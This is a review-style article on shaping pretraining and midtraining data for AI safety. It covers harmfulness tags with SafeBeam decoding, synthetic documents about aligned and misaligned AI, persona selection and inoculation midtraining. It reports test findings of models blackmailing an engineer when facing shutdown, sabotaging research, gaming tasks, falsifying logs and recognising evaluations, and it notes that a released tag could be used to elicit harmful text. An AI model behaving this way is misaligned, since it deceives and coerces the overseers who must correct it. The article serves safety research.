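Ordinary beam search would have kept "will poison" and "will talk". SafeBeam removes both violent continuations, but because it always discards half the candidates, it also removes the harmless "might call". If all six candidates were harmful, three would still pass the check. The method therefore finds the safer options among the candidates the model already gives high probability, and it depends on at least one of them being safe.

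It also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to process kN candidates at each step to look ahead for the tag, while ordinary beam search processes k. Most assistants sample one token at a time instead of using beam search, so a developer would have to change how the model runs.

### Adapting the instruction data to the tag

To keep the tag in use after pretraining, Maini and colleagues also changed the instruction data.

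The team trained all its models on UltraChat, a set of general conversations, and two safety datasets, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Refusals made up about 10% of the data. For models pretrained with the tag, the team also added a small fraction (10%) of tagged completions from WildGuardMix and left the rest of the mixture unchanged. The tag marks harmful text, so this presumably meant deliberately including some harmful answers.

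The ablations (tests that add or remove one part of the recipe) did not vary this fraction, so they don't show how much tagged data the model needs. Post-training used only supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimisation or reinforcement learning might weaken the tag more, especially if no highly rated answer contains it.

### All the models looked safe after safety tuning

The table gives attack success rates at each stage. For the base models, the team rewrote requests as unfinished harmful texts for the models to continue. For the later stages, they used four standard sets of harmful requests. The last row shows the rates after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

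| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Rewriting, refusals and moral education | With tags and SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After safety tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

A developer who tested the models only after safety tuning would have seen almost no reason to change the corpus. The differences between the models returned after they were trained on some mathematics.

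Each model returned most of the way to its base model's rate. The model with ordinary pretraining ended at 38.8%, compared with 44.1% for its base model, and the model with the full recipe ended at 8.3%, compared with 11.6%. The base models were tested with a different kind of prompt, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the elasticity hypothesis of Ji and colleagues would predict this pattern.

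Maini and colleagues describe the ordinary model's rate of complying with harmful requests as "nearly quadrupling" after benign fine-tuning, and the increase for the safety-pretrained models as marginal. Their chart shows much larger increases. The ordinary model's rate rose 24-fold, and the rate for SafeLM, which was trained with rewriting, refusals and moral education, rose from 0.7% to 23.0% without SafeBeam. SafeLM was still clearly more robust than the ordinary model.

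In the abstract of the conference version, Maini and colleagues report a reduction from 38.8% to 8.4%, which was also measured after benign fine-tuning. Immediately after safety tuning, the reduction was only from 1.6% to zero.

### What each part of the recipe contributed

To isolate the effect of each kind of text, the team started with only the pages that scored 0 and added one kind at a time. They measured each model after the same safety tuning and benign fine-tuning. The right-hand column shows each model's average score on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

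| Corpus | Attack success rate | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Safest pages only (score 0) | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Safest pages and rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% | — |
| The same, with moral education | 23.0% | 42.9% |
| Full recipe, with tags and SafeBeam | 8.3% | — |

Training only on the safest pages made the model less safe than training on everything. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that hasn't seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The result agrees with O'Brien and colleagues' tests of filtered models from this project, and with Li, Tang and colleagues' invented-drug experiment.

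Rewriting brought the largest improvement, 10.2 percentage points over the safest pages alone, and refusals brought another 8.5. These figures depend on the order in which the team added the parts. If refusals had come first, they might have produced some of the improvement credited to rewriting, because both kinds of text explain why harmful acts are wrong.

The paper's text gives a final rate of 20.0% for moral education, but two of its charts show 23.0%, which is more likely to be correct because the charts match. The text also describes the gain from moral education as the largest, but by either figure it was smaller than the gain from refusals. The improvement over the previous step was 2.1 points using the charts and 5.1 using the text. A developer with limited resources could reasonably skip moral education first.

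The final step, which lowers the rate from 23.0% to 8.3%, combines the tag in pretraining, the tagged completions in the instruction data and a new decoding method. To show that the tag has to be introduced early, the team compared the full recipe with a model first trained with the tag during instruction tuning. That model's rate was about 30%, compared with 8% for the full recipe.

This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of tagging early. The team says the late-tagged model had standard pretraining, so it apparently also lacked the rewritten text, refusals and moral education. Those additions alone had reduced the rate from 38.8% to 23.0%. A better comparison would train both models on the same rewritten corpus and introduce the tag early for one and late for the other.

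General ability changed little on average, but some scores fell. The model trained on the corpus with moral education scored lower than the one trained on the raw corpus on GSM8K (4.7% versus 7.0%) and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall (33.3% versus 35.2%). It scored 3.1 points higher on Winogrande, a commonsense reasoning test. Models of this size can barely do GSM8K, so a larger model would be a better test of whether the recipe harms mathematics.

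### Does the recipe make models refuse too much?

A model trained on many refusals might also reject harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Maini and colleagues mention "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" in their introduction, but they report no such impacts in the section it refers to.

That section describes a test with 300 harmless requests on sensitive or controversial subjects. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals. According to the chart's caption, safety pretraining "maintains or improves helpfulness". However, the chart has bars only for ordinary pretraining and safety pretraining, not for SafeBeam.

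The decoding method may explain the contradiction. The instructions to GPT-4o-mini include a fifth category, left out of the chart, for answers that contain the harmfulness tag. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a later study of the same recipe by five of the SafeLM researchers, counted such answers. With SafeBeam, the models that had trained on the interventions for longest refused slightly more harmless requests than the others, though their answers were more helpful. Those models refused slightly fewer harmless requests than the others with ordinary decoding.

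The rewritten text and refusals seem to do little harm to helpfulness by themselves, while tag-aware decoding reduces it slightly. When a model produces the tag, generation stops and the developer can show a standard refusal message, which is convenient for a harmful request but frustrating for a user whose question was innocent.

### Starting the interventions later

SafeLM was trained on rewritten and tagged text from the first token. The later study tested whether that was the best time to start. The researchers again trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, but began some on only the safest pages and introduced the interventions later. Each run used 32 H100 GPUs for six to seven days, or about 5,000 GPU-hours.

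| Start of interventions | Safe-only text first | Text with interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 600 billion tokens |
| 20% | 120 billion tokens | 480 billion tokens |
| 60% | 360 billion tokens | 240 billion tokens |
| 100% | 600 billion tokens | None |

The last model never received the interventions, so it corresponds to filtering out all unsafe text. The middle column counts all the text the model was trained on before the change, and the right-hand column counts all the text after it, only part of which was rewritten or tagged.

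The team tested each model with ordinary sampling and with SafeBeam using ten beams. They also trained a second set of models on the rewritten text and refusals but without the tags. The next table shows which starting point led to the lowest attack success rate. The last row covers GCG, the automated attack from the previous section, which searched for a suffix that would make each model begin its answer with "Sure".

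| Test | Best start with ordinary decoding | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After safety tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | About 20% (see below) | 0% |
| GCG attack | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The paper recommends different starting points for ordinary decoding after benign fine-tuning. The main text recommends starting roughly 20% of the way through pretraining. The chart caption and the conclusion favour 0% or 20%, while the abstract recommends 20% to 60% and presents benign fine-tuning as the clearest case. Only a 20% start fits all these statements, so it is the sensible choice for a developer who expects others to fine-tune the model. The results give little reason to wait until 60%.

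The base model trained only on safe pages was the least safe of the four with ordinary decoding. This supports the earlier finding about filtering, but the study only compares removing harmful text with ways of treating it. No model was trained on raw text throughout, so the study can't show how either approach compares with leaving the text alone.

### Why the decoding method might change the best start

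SafeBeam depends on the model predicting the tag accurately, and a model that sees the tag earlier gets more practice. To look for signs of this inside the models, the team trained linear classifiers on final-layer activations from 500 safe and 500 unsafe pages. The classifiers separated the two kinds of page better in models whose interventions began earlier, and the advantage was larger when the corpus included tags.

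Li, Chen and colleagues had similarly found that adding unlabelled toxic text to the corpus made toxicity easier to detect. In both cases, easier detection helped a method that acts while the model is generating text, but not necessarily ordinary decoding, which does not directly use the model's ability to recognise harm.

The researchers attribute the advantage of a delayed start to the model learning from general, safe text first and then using that foundation to learn about harmful subjects. They compare this with children, who learn language and arithmetic before they study wars. None of their experiments tested this explanation. A delayed start also puts the interventions closer to post-training, so the model may simply remember them better.

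Starting SafeBeam at 0% was best on ordinary harmful requests but not under the GCG attack, which suggests that more practice with the tag doesn't always make it more reliable. Perhaps the tag's probability is less informative for an optimised suffix, which is very unlike anything in the corpus. A developer who expects determined attackers should therefore test SafeBeam against such attacks directly, since the ranking on ordinary requests may not hold.

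### Timing or amount?

A model that starts the interventions earlier also trains on more treated text. The 0% model trained on 2.5 times as many treated tokens as the 60% model, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not control for this. SafeBeam might therefore work best with the earliest start because that model trained on more tagged text, regardless of when the text appeared.

With ordinary decoding, the model trained on the most intervention text was not the safest, so safety doesn't simply increase with the amount of that text. A moderate amount might still be best, because too many rewritten pages and refusals could make the corpus repetitive. The four runs can't show whether the middle settings did best because of when the intervention started or how much intervention text they included.

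A fairer test would put the same intervention text in every run and change only its position. For example, three models could each receive 240 billion tokens of the treated mixture, the first at the beginning of pretraining, the second in the middle and the third at the end, with safe pages for the rest of training. If the third model did best, the interventions would seem to work better when they are recent. If all three did equally well, amount would matter more than timing.

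The same problem affects the results on general ability. The average over seven benchmarks was 37.2% for the 0% start, 36.7% for 20%, 35.6% for 60% and 36.1% for safe-only training. Most of the variation comes from TriviaQA, where accuracy was 12.7% with the 0% start and 6.0% with safe-only training. Rewritten pages may supply facts that the safest pages lack, but the gain may have more to do with how the models handle that test's format than with what they know. In the original SafeLM tests, which gave much higher TriviaQA scores overall, the safe-only model did slightly better than the one with all the rewritten text, 34.6% against 33.3%.

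To measure safety with ordinary decoding, the team sampled five sets of answers. This shows how much the results vary when the same model answers again, but not how much they would vary if the team repeated pretraining. Small differences between starting at 0% and at 20% of pretraining could easily reverse in another run. The poor result for safe-only text is more credible because both studies found it.

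### Choosing a start for a planned deployment

A developer who will run the model on its own servers and has enough compute to use SafeBeam has good reason to introduce tags from the first token of pretraining. The instruction data should then include the tagged completions too.

A developer who releases the weights can't make other people use SafeBeam. Someone with the weights could also insert the tag into a prompt to make harmful text more likely, as with the "bad" tag in conditional training. For such a release, rewriting and refusals matter more than the tag, and starting about 20% of the way through pretraining is a reasonable default. The name of locuslab's released instruction-tuned model lists rewriting, refusals and moral education but no tag, so the model is probably meant for ordinary decoding.

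Neither study tested interventions limited to midtraining. Even the 60% start left 240 billion tokens of training with the intervention, more than Olmo 3 7B used for midtraining and long-context training together. Both studies measured general harms such as harassment, fraud and violence. The researchers expect that biological weapons, cyberattacks and the behaviour of AI agents would need further work, and the best starting point for these may be different.

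## Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems

Text about AI systems needs separate treatment from harmful text about people, because developers later ask the model to act as an AI system. The web has plenty of stories, essays and research papers in which an AI deceives its makers or resists being shut down. Tice and colleagues tested whether this text makes assistants behave worse, and whether adding documents about well-behaved AI systems makes them behave better.

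Self-fulfilling misalignment is the worry that a model will learn from its corpus how people expect AI systems to behave, then behave that way when a prompt identifies it as one. This depends on out-of-context learning, in which a model trained on statements about something acts on them in a different setting. For example, a model trained on many articles about a chatbot that answers in rhyme might start rhyming when a prompt gives it that chatbot's name.

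Tice and colleagues use the term alignment prior for how likely a base model is to behave well or badly once a prompt has given it a persona, such as an AI assistant. One way to write it is as an average over the characters k that the model might play:

p(action | "You are an AI") = Σ_k p(action | k) · p(k | "You are an AI")

Suppose a prompt leads a base model to play a scheming film robot 30% of the time and a dutiful helper 70% of the time. The robot chooses a misaligned action 90% of the time, and the helper does so 10% of the time. The overall rate of misaligned actions is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10, or 34%. If adding documents about well-behaved AI systems reduces the robot's share to 5%, the rate falls to 14%. Post-training can also change these shares.

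### The questions and the four corpora

The team measured the alignment prior with 4,174 two-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and a textbook, all about AI safety. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The misaligned option usually offers something useful for almost any goal, such as more power or protection from shutdown. The team asked each question in eight formats, some of which swapped the order of the options.

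Other language models then wrote documents to match the 2,671 questions that came from articles and podcasts. For each question, they wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose the aligned action, and about as many in which it chose the misaligned one. The documents took the form of news reports, research papers, lectures, science fiction and film summaries, and explained why the AI rejected the alternative. The 1,503 textbook questions had no matching documents, so they served as a held-out test.

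The team trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters. The first used the ordinary corpus, and the second used a corpus without discussion of AI. The third used the ordinary corpus plus documents about misaligned AI, and the fourth used the ordinary corpus plus documents about aligned AI. In each case, the added documents made up about 1% of the data in both pretraining and midtraining.

A crude filter for the second corpus removed any document with a term such as "OpenAI" or "large language model", and any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills" or "dangerous". It removed neutral and favourable accounts of AI along with unfavourable ones. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

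| Corpus | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

Adding aligned documents worked far better than filtering, and the benefit extended to the held-out questions. But those questions have the same format and cover similar dilemmas, so they are fairly close to the training documents.

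The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, while guessing would give 50%, so its score is weak evidence that it had learned a malicious character from the web. It may have found the questions hard, and it favoured one answer position more strongly than the other models did. The questions are easy for a strong model, since GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to imitate a misaligned AI.

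### What post-training changed

All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, based on Olmo 3's data. The next table gives results for the questions with matching documents. It also includes models that received the documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining. These models each used about 500 million tokens of documents, compared with 5.5 billion for the models that had them throughout. The "HHH" prompt was an instruction to be a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

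| Documents added | When | Base model | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, HHH prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Aligned | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Aligned | After midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
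| Misaligned | After midtraining | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

With the HHH prompt, the model given aligned documents throughout was about 24 percentage points less misaligned than the ordinary model. The corpus still made a difference after post-training, but a better ordinary pipeline might have achieved much the same result. Among the released models tested with this prompt, Olmo 2 7B had a misalignment score of 7.7% and Olmo 3 7B had one of 13.3%.

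The model given misaligned documents throughout also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, at 20.9% against 33.5%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in post-training, as Li, Chen and colleagues found with toxic text. The size of the improvement fits this idea, since with the HHH prompt, misalignment rates fell by 25 to 31 points in the three models given misaligned documents, but by only 11 in the ordinary model.

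The late versions started with such high misalignment rates that they still finished worse than the ordinary model. Misaligned documents may therefore make a model easier to correct while also increasing the amount of misalignment to be corrected. Post-training may not be responsible for all of the unexpected improvement, however. In the model that had these documents throughout, misalignment fell sharply during the first 8.4 billion tokens of midtraining, even though the documents continued to appear at the same rate. The team had no explanation for this drop. Aligned documents gave better results regardless of when they were added.

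### Safety data aimed at different risks

When tested without a system prompt, models trained on documents about well-behaved AI systems became more misaligned during post-training. Their rate of misaligned behavior rose from 9.2% to 13.2% when the documents were included throughout, and from 6.0% to 24.2% when they were included only in midtraining.

Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the stages. Their documents covered deception, power-seeking and other ways developers might lose control of an AI. The safety examples in post-training came mostly from CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, which teach a model to handle dangerous or toxic requests. A model can learn from these to refuse a request for malware without learning whether to accept being replaced.

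This explanation is plausible, but the team didn't test it. The post-training data also contained about two million examples on other subjects, and that much new material might weaken the effect of the documents even if the safety examples were well matched. A developer could separate these causes by replacing some of the refusals with conversations about deception and oversight while keeping the total amount of data the same.

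Anthropic found a similar gap in its own models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test where they faced shutdown. Nearly all the safety training had used ordinary chat, while the test gave the model an email account and other tools. The researchers concluded that, in situations the safety training had not covered, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and defaulted to what its pretraining text suggested an AI would do. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name.

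Before choosing the documents, a designer should therefore list the situations that post-training will cover. The documents can help most where post-training examples are scarce. Where both cover the same situation, the post-training examples should not teach a different response.

### How late the documents can come

Adding documents after midtraining took about a tenth as many documents as adding them throughout, and gave almost the same final result with the HHH prompt (9.4% against 9.3%). On the held-out questions, the figures were 8.7% and 7.1%. A developer can therefore apply the method to an existing base model and revise the documents without repeating pretraining.

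Concentrating the documents may have mattered as much as putting them last, so the experiment doesn't show that adding them late is itself an advantage. The documents made up half of the text in the extra stage after midtraining, compared with about 1% in the other versions. The two late versions had the same amount of document text, but the one with concentrated documents did better after post-training.

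Filtering added little once the aligned documents were in the corpus. Removing other discussion of AI lowered the final rate from 9.3% to 7.3% when the aligned documents were included throughout, but raised it from 9.4% to 12.4% when they were added after midtraining. For most developers, such a small and inconsistent benefit would not justify the loss of knowledge about AI.

### Capability and later fine-tuning

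The aligned documents lowered the average score on seven benchmarks from 49% to 45% when the model saw them throughout training, and to 47% in both versions that added them late. Some benchmarks had larger losses. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the model with documents throughout scored 74%, against 85% for the ordinary model. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, it scored 55% against 66%. The late versions lost little or nothing on ARC-Easy but dropped from 53% to 47% on MMLU.

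Some of this may be chance, since the team trained each model once. The PIQA score of the model given misaligned documents throughout also fell, to 54%, so the drop probably has little to do with the good behaviour in the documents. Adding the documents changed the order of the data, though it removed no web text. The web corpus had also already been tuned for several of these tests.

Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python conversations. Misalignment stayed close to its post-training level. Under Ji and colleagues' elasticity hypothesis, the ordinary model should have drifted back towards its rate before post-training. The SafeLM models did return most of the way to theirs after training on mathematics, but post-training had changed their rates much more. It had lowered the ordinary model's rate by only about 10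 points, which left little to reverse.

The documents did not protect against emergent misalignment. The team fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, and all of them became broadly misaligned. After the financial training, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

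*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a similar lack of protection in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its documents instead presented reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task) as a way to help developers find flaws in their training environments. The team hoped that a model with this belief could learn to game a task without concluding that it was a bad character. About 200 million tokens of these documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. The model was already post-trained, and the team used LoRA, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect from the same documents in pretraining.

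### OpenAI's test with reasoning models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used the same kind of documents in a pipeline closer to that of a commercial reasoning model. A team led by Tomek Korbak took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of aligned documents and another on the same amount of misaligned documents. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering, without any safety training.

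On the original two-choice questions, the model trained with aligned documents did best and the one trained with misaligned documents did worst. The gaps were smaller than in the earlier experiment, and all three models chose the aligned answer more often. The gaps were even smaller on the textbook questions.

The order did not hold in chat. OpenAI used seven tests, including tests of deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT traffic, compliance with its published rules for model behaviour, and advice on difficult moral trade-offs. Aligned and misaligned documents led to similar scores on five tests. Aligned documents led to better results in a blackmail scenario, but misaligned documents led to better results on the test of moral trade-offs.

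More surprisingly, on every chat test, both models did at least as well as the model trained without the documents. OpenAI suggests that the documents made AI safety more salient, however the AI in them behaved. The comparison can't confirm or rule this out, because the model without the documents had no extra training. A fourth model trained on 340 million tokens about an unrelated subject would have been a useful control.

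The agentic tests gave the models tools and opportunities to misbehave, for instance by falsifying a log or cheating on an impossible programming task. Aligned documents reduced misbehavior on some tests and increased it on others. The three models' average results across all the tests did not differ significantly.

### Scale, dose, timing and distance

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single comparison explains the weaker result.

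| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini |
| Document tokens | 5.5 billion throughout, or about 500 million late | 340 million |
| Documents' share of the stage | About 1%, or 50% after midtraining | 100% |
| Post-training | SFT and DPO, with some safety data | SFT and RL, with no safety data |
| Main tests | Two-choice questions | Two-choice questions, chat and agentic tasks |

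The smaller dose is unlikely to be the main reason, since 500 million tokens were enough for a large effect in the earlier experiment. But a commercial model probably trains on far more web text, so the same number of documents may have less effect. Late insertion alone is equally unlikely to explain the result, because it worked well in the smaller model.

Reinforcement learning (RL) could well have weakened the effect. On the two-choice questions, the aligned-document model's score stayed level or fell slightly during RL, while most chat scores improved in all three models. RL may have taught general habits, such as careful reasoning about a request, that mattered more in realistic conversations than the documents did.

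How closely the tests resemble the documents probably matters most. Tice and colleagues found signs of this when they gave their models a personality questionnaire, with questions such as whether to ruin a rival's business in revenge. Aligned documents reduced manipulative and callous answers in the base model, but post-training removed most of the difference. The documents also had little effect on broader traits such as agreeableness. The earlier experiment had no agentic tests, so OpenAI's result on such tests does not contradict it.

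OpenAI also raises the possibility that training on stories about AI safety tests teaches a model to recognise such tests. The model might then behave well when tested without behaving better in use. Neither experiment controlled for this, which is particularly concerning here because the two-choice questions closely resemble the documents.

### Better results from Anthropic and Google

Anthropic had more success with documents that did not resemble its tests. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about an AI that followed Anthropic's principles for Claude. After ordinary chat training, the model misbehaved significantly less in scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail or sabotage, even though the stories were not about either. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the principles, which are covered in the next section, cut the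 blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The stories showed an AI's decisions and explained them. One set of about 12,000 stories portrayed characters who set healthy boundaries or stayed calm in hard conversations, often with an inner monologue. Adding this set reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic doesn't know whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

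Fiction had failed in experiments by Tice and colleagues. They tried 881 million tokens of public-domain novels rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal artificial companion. The novels did far worse than the documents matched to the questions. The researchers suggest this may be because most of the text in a novel is plot and scenery, or because a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't apply the lesson to a high-stakes dilemma. Anthropic's results make the second explanation more plausible, although its stories were also written with more attention to the AI's reasoning.

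The gains lasted through reinforcement learning (RL) in a small Claude model, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour. A commenter on the forum post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* objected that Anthropic had not shown that the gains survive RL "in other directions". OpenAI's experiment comes closer to testing this, because its RL rewarded only correct answers. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their documents to stop a model from learning to game tasks if its training rewards doing so.

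Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes similar work on Gemini 3 Flash. Training on documents about Gemini showing good traits improved results on most of four safety tests. Fine-tuning on example conversations alone improved results on all four, and adding the documents often improved them further. The team spent weeks without a positive result and often saw serious losses of capability. Early versions of the model could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them.

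Much of the work went into removing repeated patterns from the documents. In many early ones, a character complained about something Gemini did and then suddenly changed their mind. Each document was reasonable alone, but together they may have taught the model a confused lesson. The team also warns that if every document describes a situation where a trait is appropriate, the model may learn to show the trait all the time. A useful set should therefore include cases where the trait isn't called for and the AI doesn't show it.

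The most consistent benefit across these projects is a reduction in blackmail. Aligned documents reduced blackmail in OpenAI's otherwise disappointing chat tests, and a University of Oxford summary of research on documents about Claude's principles also reports less of it. The same summary reports that some other benefits faded when models faced pressure or conflicting values. The blackmail scenario closely follows a familiar plot, an AI threatened with shutdown, so a model's behavior in this test may depend unusually heavily on stories in its corpus.

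### When post-training contradicts the documents

Later examples can also contradict the documents, which is a more direct mismatch than a missing topic. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied what happens when a few examples do this. They invented a world where an AI assigns trading voyages to crews. A fictional charter requires it to choose by qualifications and by which crews have had the least work. The rival motive is to hire the cheapest crew.

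The team trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers who followed the charter. After basic instruction training, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments where the cheapest crew was also the right choice under the charter. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

They then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, only 2% of the total, changed so that the AI chose the cheaper crew against the charter. The rate fell to 13%. Contrary examples also weakened the opposite behavior. A model trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but this fell to 46% when the same share of fine-tuning examples was contrary. Using up to a billion tokens in midtraining did not remove the problem.

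The model that had stopped following the charter still described and endorsed it in ordinary conversation about as often as before. Asking the model about its values would therefore not have revealed the change, so developers need to test a model's decisions as well as its stated beliefs.

Reinforcement learning (RL) also weakened the effect, even without contrary examples. In a Gemma model that answered without written reasoning, the documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but only 8 after RL. When Baines and colleagues let the model reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheaper crew.

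This is a severe test because every fine-tuning example concerned the exact decision the team later measured. Real post-training covers thousands of tasks, so 2% of the data would rarely bear on one choice. But within a narrow area such as programming, a few rewarded shortcuts could easily be the only relevant evidence the model gets. The experiments also used invented rules, and most settings had only one run.

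Post-training data can unintentionally contradict the added documents. Brazilek and Seawell (2026) report in *Helpfulness Hurts* that compassion values added in midtraining weakened during standard helpfulness training, by amounts that varied by domain. Before adding documents, a developer could search the planned post-training data for examples in which the assistant acts against the behavior the documents describe. Correcting a few hundred such examples would probably cost less than generating more documents.

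### A new name for the assistant

Filtering out discussion of AI leaves a model ignorant of a subject users will ask about. It also removes the text a model would need to understand why people consider some AI behaviour dangerous. The commenter on *Claude is now alignment pretrained* adds that a sufficiently capable model could work out reasons to misbehave even if it had never seen an example.

A possible alternative is to use special tokens. The developer keeps ordinary text about AI but adds documents about a new kind of entity, which has its own token and always behaves well. Post-training then tells the assistant that it is this entity. The prompt would no longer mention AI in the average at the start of this section, so the film robots should have less influence on the result.

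Tice and colleagues tried a first version with 28,872 stories (about 346 million tokens) in which the special entity displayed traits from a list of principles. Telling the base model that it was this entity made it less misaligned than the ordinary model, though the documents matched to the questions worked much better. These models had trained on the filtered corpus, so some of the improvement may have come from filtering. The experiment also didn't test the idea's main attraction, which is that the developer could leave the rest of the corpus unchanged.

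Some of the same researchers later used a token for the opposite purpose. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) wrote documents in which AI systems misbehave in a special "quarantine" context and behave normally elsewhere. They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of these documents, fine-tuned it on risky advice with the quarantine token in the system prompt, and then tested it without the token.

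The model trained on these documents gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model with the same system prompts but no such documents. Misalignment on broader tests fell from 41% to 17%. The model still picked up harmless features of the training answers, such as writing in German. Documents of this kind can therefore reduce emergent misalignment, which the documents about well-behaved AI did not do. This is perhaps because the model learns from them how to interpret the bad examples to come.

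The method did not work reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family. Prompts that resembled the quarantine instructions also brought back some of the bad behaviour, even without the token. Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice further and did about as well on the broader tests. It also needs no special corpus, so a developer considering a new token should try it first.

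## Writing the intended assistant's values into the corpus

The documents in the previous section describe AI systems from the outside, in news reports, papers and stories. A designer can also add text in the voice of the intended assistant, so the model learns what that character thinks about many subjects. Post-training then has to connect the assistant role to a character the model already knows.

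### The persona selection model

The reasoning behind this design comes from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), in which researchers at Anthropic build on earlier writers' ideas. To predict a novel or a forum thread well, a language model needs some grasp of what each speaker knows and wants. Pretraining therefore teaches it to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training selects one of these, the Assistant, and refines its traits.

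On this view, every post-training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. If we treat training as Bayesian updating, which is only an approximation, we can write

p(persona | examples) ∝ p(persona) · p(examples | persona)

The corpus determines the first factor on the right and post-training determines the second, so the corpus matters most when the post-training examples fit different personas equally well. Suppose the corpus makes an honest persona nine times as likely as a flattering one. Examples that both personas would produce equally often leave the odds at 9 to 1. But if the flattering persona is ten times as likely as the honest one to produce a certain example, two such examples change the odds to 9 to 100.

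Marks and colleagues cite several kinds of evidence. In a study of GPT-4o, one internal feature strongly controlled emergent misalignment and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model completed the phrase with "making paperclips", a stock goal in stories about AI takeovers. It is hard to see how post-training would have rewarded that answer.

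*The Assistant Axis* presents evidence that post-training selects the assistant persona only weakly. Its researchers found a direction in models' activations that tracks how closely the current persona resembles the usual assistant. They conclude that post-training moves models towards one region of persona space but "only loosely tethers them to it".

Some model behaviour doesn't look like any persona. Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, said no and immediately corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to a model simulating a character badly. The explanation is plausible for arithmetic, but it makes their theory hard to disprove, because almost any odd behaviour could count as a failed simulation. They are also unsure whether a model might have goals of its own, separate from any persona. If so, a better persona in the corpus would leave those goals unchanged.

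One recommendation is to add good AI role models to the training data, especially ones with traits that are rare in fiction, such as comfort with shutdown or the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself.

### Synthetic Persona Pretraining

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, put a persona into the corpus from the first token. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, wellbeing and the use of power. A language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, then wrote short first-person reflections on web documents, citing the relevant articles by number. One article rejects emotional manipulation and tricks that exploit people's biases, and the model might cite it when objecting to the false urgency of a fake countdown on a sales page.

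The team scored 500 billion tokens of text with the SafeLM classifier. They chose every document with a score of 3 or more, plus a random sample of harmless documents with the same number of tokens. Together these made up 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the total. They then added the reflections as follows:

1. Pick a random point in the document, usually after the first fifth. The generator sees only the text before that point.
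2. Insert a special assistant token there, followed by the reflection, which averages 53 tokens.
3. Train the model on both the document and the reflection, but not on predicting the assistant token.
4. Stop the rest of the document from drawing on the reflection, and number its token positions as if the reflection weren't there.

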